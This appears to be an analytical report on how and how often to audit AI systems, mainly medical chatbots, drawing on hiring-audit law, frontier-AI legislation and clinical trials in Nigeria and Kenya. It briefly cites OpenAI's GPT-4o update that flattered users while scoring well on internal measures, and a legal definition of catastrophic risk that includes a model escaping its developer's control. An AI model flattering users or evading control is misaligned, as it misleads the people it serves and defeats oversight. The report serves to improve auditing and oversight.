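The first term is the cost of auditing and the second the cost of undetected faults. The total is lowest at T = √(2C/(λh)), where the two terms are equal. Suppose an audit costs $50,000, two faults arise each year, and a fault left alone for a year does $400,000 of harm:

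| Interval | Cost of audits | Cost of undetected faults | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $600,000 | $33,000 | $633,000 |
| 4 months | $150,000 | $133,000 | $283,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $400,000 | $450,000 |

The best interval here is 4.2 months. Because the formula takes a square root, errors in the estimates have a fairly small effect on the interval. If faults turn out to be four times as common, the best interval halves. The hardest term to set is h, because someone has to put a value on harm to patients, and a company that bears little of that harm will favour longer intervals than its users would.

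### Audits after every change

Since most faults follow a change, an auditor could instead test the system whenever something changes. The auditor would then find the faults that matter most, those introduced by a new version, sooner. A full audit after every change would be far too expensive, since 50 audits a year at $50,000 each would cost $2.5 million. In practice, a company would run a short set of fixed questions after small changes and a full audit after large ones.

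Somebody then has to decide which changes are small, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult. Its traffic change of 29 August looked routine, and when complaints rose sharply that day, nobody immediately connected the two. Changes can also cause problems in combination. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, bundled changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

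Auditing after every change also requires knowing when changes happen. A hospital that rents its chatbot may not hear that the vendor has replaced the model, and it gets no notice when its mix of patients changes. The schedule therefore also needs a fixed date for the next audit, even if no change is reported. Otherwise, changes in the users could go unexamined for years.

### Continuous monitoring

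Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a system breaks a rule, and to intervene when that risk passes a threshold. They suggest borrowing from statistical methods for making successive decisions as data arrive. Some of these methods avoid the false alarms that repeated checks of the results usually cause.

In one simple version, a hospital tolerates a failure rate of 2% and wants an alarm if the rate reaches 4%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Every failed output multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and every acceptable output multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. As long as the true rate stays at or below 2%, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the true rate is 4%, the alarm sounds after about 400 outputs on average.

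If the true rate is 2.5%, the system is over the limit, but the score tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The monitor also reacts more slowly after a long good spell. After 1,000 outputs at 2%, the score is typically around 0.002, and a new fault that doubles the rate then takes nearly 1,200 outputs to trigger the alarm instead of 400. The hospital could restart the score every month, but each restart adds a chance of up to 5% of a false alarm, or up to 46% over a year. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 240 brings the yearly risk back to 5% at most, but the same fault then takes about 700 outputs to trigger the alarm.

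Grading is the larger burden, because every output counted in the score needs a verdict. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer may become known late or never. A missed diagnosis may not be discovered for weeks, and until then the output counts as acceptable. If an AI model does the grading, a change in the grader can be mistaken for a change in the audited system.

They also note that nobody has agreed on what to monitor. US regulations provide a rule of thumb for fairness in hiring, but many researchers simply expect to recognise safety when they see it. Without a definition, an auditor can't compute a violation rate. Continuous monitoring therefore suits criteria that software can check quickly, such as stray foreign characters or a missing emergency number, and is much weaker against harms that nobody has defined.

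### Matching the schedule to the system

Paragon Health Institute proposes sorting medical devices by why their output varies. Devices that behave predictably or could do little harm would stay under existing safety rules with no extra checks. Of the rest, those whose programs add no randomness but adapt to new data would go through periodic revalidation, in which testers rerun the original test set. Those with built-in variation, such as devices based on language models, would need performance monitoring with data from actual use.

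If the intervals between reruns were one, two, four and eight months, for example, four tests would cover 15 months, and the early tests would probably detect an unstable device. Lengthening the intervals makes sense for a device that adapts gradually, because its past stability is some evidence of its future stability. It makes less sense for sudden faults, because 15 months of good results are only weak evidence of how the device will perform after its next software update. The interval should therefore probably return to one month after any large change.

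The institute wants hospitals that pool their figures to count harmless malfunctions as well as harmful ones, because the harmless ones are early signs of trouble. Comparing hospitals could also show when a problem comes from how one hospital uses the device. Two weaknesses are that participation is voluntary and that a hospital that records its errors carelessly would appear to have few.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. They would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals, and use software to monitor things that change fast, such as the behaviour of the programming interface. They would also hold a review after a major release or serious incident. They warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days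 or weeks", so each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For instance, a certificate might cover one model version with one set of instructions and expire when either changes.

Combining these schedules seems better than using any one alone, because each misses different problems. The audits that governments have required so far mostly take place at fixed intervals.

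### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required yearly audits of hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders*, 2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

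The audit centres on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

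The measure covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and it doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would have impact ratios close to 1. The audits examine the tool's outputs for differences between groups, but they don't measure how often the hiring decisions are wrong.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which came from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In 83% of the audits, data on sex or race were missing for some applicants, which can greatly change the ratios. Suppose that another 50 people applied in the example above and did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their ratio 0.53. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated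 such extremes for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that such extremes are unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real applicants. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

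Repeating the audit each year, which should reveal drift, worked no better. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the previous audit and, if so, could not have detected any change. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier result.

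The New York State Comptroller examined the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one breach of the rules, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same 32. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% were misdirected and never reached the agency.

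Many employers may never have had an audit to review. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The others did not necessarily break the law, because companies largely decide for themselves whether it covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An employer that gives the software less weight than some other criterion can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

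The law remained in force after the comptroller's report. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they do little to deter employers if reviewers miss most violations.

### Illinois and the White House accord

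Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The yearly audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Similar laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety information but not to hire an auditor.

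The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and to describe any important departures from it. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. This is a controls audit, in which the auditor checks that the developer has written a safety framework, follows it and publishes what it must, but doesn't have to measure how often the model fails.

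The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework would therefore not cover a chatbot that gives one patient in 50 the wrong dose, or faults like those that degraded Claude in 2025.

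The White House accord of 29 September 2026 follows the same pattern but has no legal force. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, which National Law Review describes as four layers of checks. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
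- an external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It names no auditors, sets no qualifications for them and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also does not prescribe a common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The document leaves open turning the four layers into law later.

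### The case for controls audits

The main argument for auditing a company's controls is that they change more slowly than its models. A model's measured failure rate may be useless after the next release, but a company with a good process for testing releases will probably still have it a year later. On this view, a yearly audit makes sense because the controls it examines are likely to last the year. National Law Review adds that a duty to maintain effective controls may stay relevant longer than detailed rules on how to build a model.

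Supporters also point to finance, where outside auditors see confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies now face less outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains do. They propose four assurance levels so that the public can judge how much confidence a particular audit deserves instead of simply trusting it.

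Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the companies closest to the state of the art. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

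The comparison with finance is weaker in one respect. A financial auditor examines a company's controls and gives an opinion on its figures, but an auditor under the Illinois law has few figures to check. The closest equivalent is the summary of risk assessments that a large developer must publish with each new or substantially modified frontier model. An auditor could reasonably test whether those summaries are accurate, since the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but does not have to repeat the assessments.

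### Standards, payment and the pace of releases

Critics say that "independent audit" means little until someone defines it. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that under the White House accord two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and would therefore gain from formal standards, but that doesn't make her example less plausible.

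Some evidence from New York City is consistent with the worry that auditors are reluctant to upset clients. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor said tools had "passed" even where data on race or sex were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though this may partly reflect which reports companies published.

The Illinois law deals with some of these conflicts. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions do not stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and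 a body to oversee auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Without such changes, it seems unwise to treat a clean report from an auditor the company chose as strong evidence.

There may also be too few qualified people. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

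The objection about speed is strong against output audits but only partly succeeds against the Illinois law. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a yearly test of outputs would have examined perhaps one version in five. The Illinois law also requires developers to provide a summary with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and normally send the state an assessment of risks from their internal use of models every three months. But the developers write these documents themselves, and an outsider might not examine the process behind them until months later. Outside checks can be faster. Desai mentions a new scheme from two American organisations, the AICPA and AIUC, that combines an established type of controls audit with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. On average, the next test would then come about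 six weeks after a new fault appeared.

### Testing whether a control works

The Anthropic faults show that an audit of controls can miss problems if it checks only procedures. In July 2025, an auditor would have found a validation process with benchmarks, spot checks and gradual releases, and could fairly have reported that the company followed it. A month later, that process did not detect that some of Claude's answers were getting worse.

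A more demanding audit would test the controls by planting faults. With the company's agreement, the auditor could misroute 1% of the requests in a test environment, or insert a subtle error into the code that picks tokens, without telling the monitoring team when. The auditor could then report how large a fault had to be before the team noticed it, and how many days that took. Anthropic has built evaluations that would help, because they can more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones.

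Such a test would at least add numbers to a controls audit. If the team caught all of 30 planted faults, the upper bound on the share it misses would be about 10%, by the rule of three. That bound would apply only to faults like the planted ones, so the auditor should include some that the company has never seen and some as small as the 0.8% fault that went unnoticed for most of August.

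## When trials and audits examine the same system

An auditor who plants faults in a company's software can learn whether staff notice bad answers, but not whether those answers would have hurt anyone. To find that out, researchers have to compare the grades given to the advice with separate evidence about the patients. Teams in Nigeria and Kenya made this comparison for AI tools that advise health workers. In both countries, the written records improved more than anything else the researchers measured.

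### Two readings of the same care plans in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model as a source of second opinions at two private clinics in Kano. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health workers, who train for three years. The worker drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions, read the model's feedback and wrote a revised plan. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently, chose the treatment and later graded both plans without knowing which was which.

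The researchers randomised only the order in which physicians read the plans, because physicians tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly. All the patients received the physician's care, so the study cannot show whether AI help made anyone healthier. It covers 660 visits, but because of a software error, physicians always read the unassisted plan first until 25 February 2025. The results for physicians' grades therefore come from the 491 later visits.

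The health workers said the tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits. They changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no gain. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and AI help lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −4.0 to +2.2). The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell slightly, by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. Some of the improvement might have come from taking a second look at the plan rather than from the tool.

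Three academic physicians from Kano also read the notes of 59 patients, with two of them reviewing each case. They were much keener on the assisted plans:

| Change with AI help, same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
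| Plans judged less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All four changes in the academics' column are statistically significant, but none of the examining physicians' are. However, the 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases in which the examining physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

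Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had prompted extra care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. They had the physician's notes, all the test results and the health worker's plans, but they had not met the patients. The examining physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep up the treatment.

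Laboratory tests provided evidence independent of either group's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, then checked whether the health workers' plans would have tested and treated the right people. With AI help, workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model's advice was to confirm malaria before treating it, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

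Workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. About 11% of screened patients had anaemia, so 27 tests given at random would find about three cases on average, though they would find one or none about a fifth of the time. Wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions barely changed.

The health workers were barely better than chance at picking out helpful advice. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare each one with the examining physician's own plan. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. Workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, but if workers were filtering the advice usefully, the gap should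 be much larger.

### The Kenyan tool before its trial

Reviewers graded AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, in three studies before that trial's results came out. The tool's first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. The quality team at Penda Health, which runs the clinics, scored 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. One case had too little documentation to score. None of the advice was unsafe, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the rate of unsafe advice is about 3%.

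A later review of the same version found far more problems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Health, 2026) reports that newly recruited Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful advice in 115, or 7.8% (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%). At that rate, a random sample of 99 consultations would contain no potentially harmful advice about three times in 10,000, so sampling chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

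The two studies probably defined harm differently. Penda's team gave each response one overall score, while the later reviewers answered a separate question about harm that also covered overlooked diagnoses. They rated 37 cases, or 2.5%, as major safety concerns. At that rate, a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible. One reviewer accounted for ten of the 37, and when the researchers reread the major cases, they found that many were matters of judgement. The same panel rated 99% of the responses as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. When asked a general question about quality, reviewers can therefore miss problems that they would report if asked specifically about harm.

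The safety study's most worrying finding is that clinicians fully or partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice, though this comparison may exaggerate the problem. In most of the major cases, the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing could count as having adopted harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice meant revising the notes. Penda's follow-up checks found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

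Version 2, from January 2025, ran in the background and showed the green, yellow and red signals that officers later saw in the trial. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians who did not know which group each visit was in read the records of 5,666 of these visits. In the main period, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

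| Evidence on AI Consult | Version | Judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, 100 cases | 1 | Penda's quality team | No unsafe advice |
| Safety study, 1,469 cases | 1 | Recruited Kenyan physicians | Potentially harmful advice in 7.8% |
| Rollout, 5,666 records | 2 | Physicians reading the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Rollout, telephone calls | 2 | Patients | No significant difference |
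| Randomised trial, 9,347 patients | 2 | Physicians judging reported events | No significant difference in treatment failure |

OpenAI paid for the rollout study, selected the physicians who read the records, and took part in the analysis. The blinding limits how much this could bias the grades, but an independent panel would have been more convincing.

### Why better records did not show up in patients' health

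One explanation is that reviewers see only the record, and a fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. By the end of the rollout, the median note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. Treatment errors were 13% lower with AI when physicians graded the records, and 22% lower when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because the tool is also a language model assessing the notes, so clinicians who meet its standards may also score well with an AI grader. The Nigerian academics' enthusiasm also fits this explanation. Still, better writing is unlikely to fully explain the Kenyan results, because the physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in the AI group.

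Another explanation is that people ignore or misuse what the AI tells them. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month of the rollout, a change that could be due to chance. The larger fall came after Penda made the tool more reliable, began coaching clinicians, and started showing them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, and officers fully followed only a fifth of the red-alert advice. Weak uptake could well have reduced the AI's effect in the trial. But it cannot explain why reviewers and patients gave different answers within the rollout, because the reviewers graded what clinicians finally did, which already reflected any advice they had ignored.

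In Nigeria, persuading workers to follow more of the advice would have had drawbacks as well as benefits. For every 100 patients, workers adopted about 74 recommendations that moved their plans towards the physician's and 44 that moved them away. If they had adopted every recommendation, the figures would have been 198 and 132. The net gain would have more than doubled, from 30 to 66, but the number of changes away from the physician's plans would have tripled.

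The remaining explanation, that the outcome was too insensitive, seems the most convincing for Kenya. Reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the rollout visits without AI, yet treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most people with a cough or an upset stomach recover even if their treatment is wrong. If every treatment failure came from an error, and AI prevented 13% of errors, dangerous and harmless alike, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 43,000 patients per arm to detect this, even before allowing for clustering, and the Kenyan trial had about 4,700. Its result is therefore compatible with the reviewers' findings.

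Only about 39% of patients answered the telephone calls, and their reports may partly reflect whether they got the medicines they wanted. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all appropriate), so using this outcome to judge care could make worse prescribing look better.

The trial's control group may also have learned from the tool. Enrolment began four days after the rollout study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some officers in the control arm had probably just used AI Consult for weeks. During the rollout, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes unprompted. If officers in the control arm kept this habit, the two arms of the trial became more alike.

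The quality of the model's advice probably mattered more to the Nigerian result than the sensitivity of the outcome measure. The physicians there found errors in most plans, which left plenty of room to notice an improvement, so an insensitive measure does not explain the result. Abaluck and colleagues tested whether poor notes were to blame by giving the model the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's. The model's suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

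### Auditing a system during its trial

These studies would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had planned the grading and the comparison of patients together. Penda did part of this with what it called shadow mode, in which the tool also ran for clinicians without access to it and recorded its advice without showing it to them. Reviewers could then see what advice the comparison group would have received. By the end of the rollout, about 40% of visits in that group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 20% in the AI group.

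Shadow mode also creates an ethical problem. In three safety reports from the comparison group, silent red alerts might have prevented an error if the clinician had seen and followed them. One report concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. Staff who read such alerts as they arrive will have to act on them, and the comparison group will then no longer get its usual care. Before the trial, the researchers should decide who will read the alerts and which ones justify stepping in.

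A trial in Beijing includes a much more intensive audit. Its protocol, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), describes AI-HEALS, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat for people recovering from a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The chatbot retrieves relevant passages from a library of reviewed medical texts, and a commercial language model, Doubao Pro-32k, uses them to write the answer. The researchers randomly assigned 86 patients aged 18 to 59 to normal care with or without the chatbot for three months. The main outcome is a questionnaire score for how well patients manage their condition.

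The protocol fixes the model version for the whole trial and requires the version behind every answer to be logged. Trained researchers read all the conversations daily, and each week two clinical experts independently grade a random 20% of the answers. A single critical error, such as telling a patient to stop a blood-thinning drug or failing to send someone with chest pain to a doctor, suspends the question-and-answer function until the team has corrected and retested it. Smaller errors also suspend the function if one type occurs three times in a week or if more than 5% of the answers in a spot check are poor.

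If each of the 43 chatbot users asks only one question a week, the minimum the protocol expects, the weekly sample contains about nine answers. A single poor answer is then 11% of the sample, which exceeds the 5% limit. Nine answers are also far too few to measure precisely whether the experts reach the required kappa of at least 0.80. Pooling several weeks would give more meaningful figures, and the daily reading would still catch urgent problems.

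Weekly updates to the system also correct errors that reviewers find. So although the model stays the same, patients in the twelfth week may use a noticeably better chatbot than patients in the first. If the trial succeeds, it will have shown the benefit of a chatbot whose conversations people read every day and whose mistakes they fix every week, not of the software alone.

This does not make the design a bad one, because leaving a known dangerous answer in place to keep an experiment tidy would be indefensible. Researchers can make the result easier to use by publishing every change, the number of answers reviewers corrected and the staff hours this took. They could also hold back harmless improvements, such as better wording, until the trial ends. A hospital could then see how much of the audit it needs to buy along with the chatbot.

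### Carrying a trial's result over to a new version

Vendors have often replaced a system by the time its trial results are published. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts any change, even an edited prompt, as a new version. Running a new trial after every such change would be impossible. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) gives a more practical rule, that hospitals should revalidate its tool locally after any substantive change to the model, the prompts or the way the tool retrieves information.

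*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after a material change to a system, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but they need new evidence for claims about the system's outputs. It adds that fast releases may make a proposed use impractical, but evidence about an old model still does not apply to a new one by default.

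Auditors can work out how much of a trial's result survives by giving both versions the same inputs. Suppose that 2% of patients came to harm in the trial of the old version, spread evenly over all kinds of case, and that the new version gives the same advice in a share a of cases. Nothing is known about the others, so the new rate of harm lies between

a × 2% and a × 2% + (1 − a)

The range is about 2% to 3% with 99% agreement, which may be good enough, but 1.3% to 36.3% with 65% agreement, which is too wide to be useful. In three case studies of medical AI models, *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) found that successive versions agreed only 46% to 65% of the time. The paper proposes reusing data from the old trial where the versions agree, so that a new trial, though still necessary, needs fewer patients and costs less.

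To narrow the range without a trial, clinicians can compare the old and new answers wherever they differ, without knowing which is which. If they find the new answers at least as good, concluding that patients will do at least as well requires a strong assumption that the update affects patients only through the things the clinicians check, and that people respond to equally good answers as they did in the trial.

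The assumption is reasonable when a developer corrects an out-of-date telephone number or delivers the same answers faster. It is doubtful when a new model sounds more confident, because patients may then act on its advice more often or stop calling the pharmacist. It also fails if graders prefer answers that do not help patients, as may have happened with the Nigerian academics and some of the assisted plans. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o illustrates a similar risk, since it did well on the company's measures but was worse for users.

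### A programme for one clinic chatbot

Suppose that the imaginary clinic's chatbot now belongs to a network of clinics and answers 20,000 questions a month about medicines, 1% of which concern signs of an emergency. The thresholds below are examples, and a real network would have to choose its own.

Before release, auditors collect questions that patients have sent to the network's pharmacists, in their original wording, and draw a stratified sample: 300 each on tablet times, side effects and children's doses, and 1,000 on emergencies. Two pharmacists grade each answer. The chatbot passes only if none of the emergency answers is dangerous. That result would put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers to emergency questions at 0.3%, or about seven a year. Even a chatbot that answers only one in 1,000 emergency questions dangerously would fail 63% of the time.

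In the trial, the network randomly assigns patients to use the chatbot or to contact the pharmacist as before. The main outcome is whether they take their medicine as prescribed for a month. Now 70% do, and the network will tolerate a fall of at most three percentage points. Ruling out a larger fall takes about 3,700 patients per arm. Pharmacists also visit a few hundred randomly chosen patients in each arm to check what they are really taking, because a double dose might not show up in the chat log or a questionnaire. The chatbot version stays fixed, except that staff correct dangerous answers at once and record each correction.

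Suppose that 72% of chatbot users take their medicine properly, compared with 70% in the control arm. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to +4.1 points. The chatbot passes, although the trial has not shown it is better than the pharmacist. Auditors then grade 500 conversations from the trial to estimate the failure rate of the version that patients used.

**After each change.** The size of the audit depends on the change:

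| Event | Audit |
|---|---|
| A corrected fact, such as opening hours | 200 fixed questions, on the same day |
| New instructions or new reference texts | 1,000 stored questions, with old and new answers compared blind |
| A new underlying model | The full pre-release audit and the blind comparison |
| Three months without a reported change | 500 recent conversations |

The old chatbot's answers also varied from run to run, so auditors ask both versions each stored question several times and compare how often each version gives each piece of advice. If the old version told people to call a pharmacist in 90% of runs and the new one does so in 80%, the auditors count the difference as a tenth of a changed answer.

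**When to run a new trial.** In the first trial, the chatbot at worst lowered the share of patients who take their medicine properly by 0.1 percentage points, and the network tolerates a fall of three points. If an update changes the advice for fewer than 2.9% of patients, the total fall stays within three points even if all of them stop taking their medicine, provided that everyone else behaves as before. Each patient asks about five questions a month, so if 0.5% of answers change, about 2.5% of patients receive at least one changed answer that month, and the first trial's result still applies. If 2% of answers change, nearly 10% of patients receive one, and the network needs either a new trial or a good reason to trust the graders' view that the changes are harmless.

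Other events should lead to a new trial however well the audits go:

- the chatbot starts to serve a new group, such as parents of young children
- it gains a new power, such as changing a dose or renewing a prescription
- patients start to use it differently, for instance by making a fifth fewer calls to the pharmacist than they did in the trial
- audit scores hold steady or rise while patients collect fewer of their repeat prescriptions

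A dangerous answer is a different matter. Staff should withdraw the affected function first and decide about further trials later.

The obvious design for the next trial compares the new version of the chatbot with the old one, so no patient loses a service they have come to rely on. But if each trial allows the new version to be up to three points worse than the previous one, the chatbot could be nine points worse than the original after three updates without failing any trial. The network can prevent this by measuring the three-point limit from the original 70%, or by including an arm in which patients go back to asking the pharmacist.
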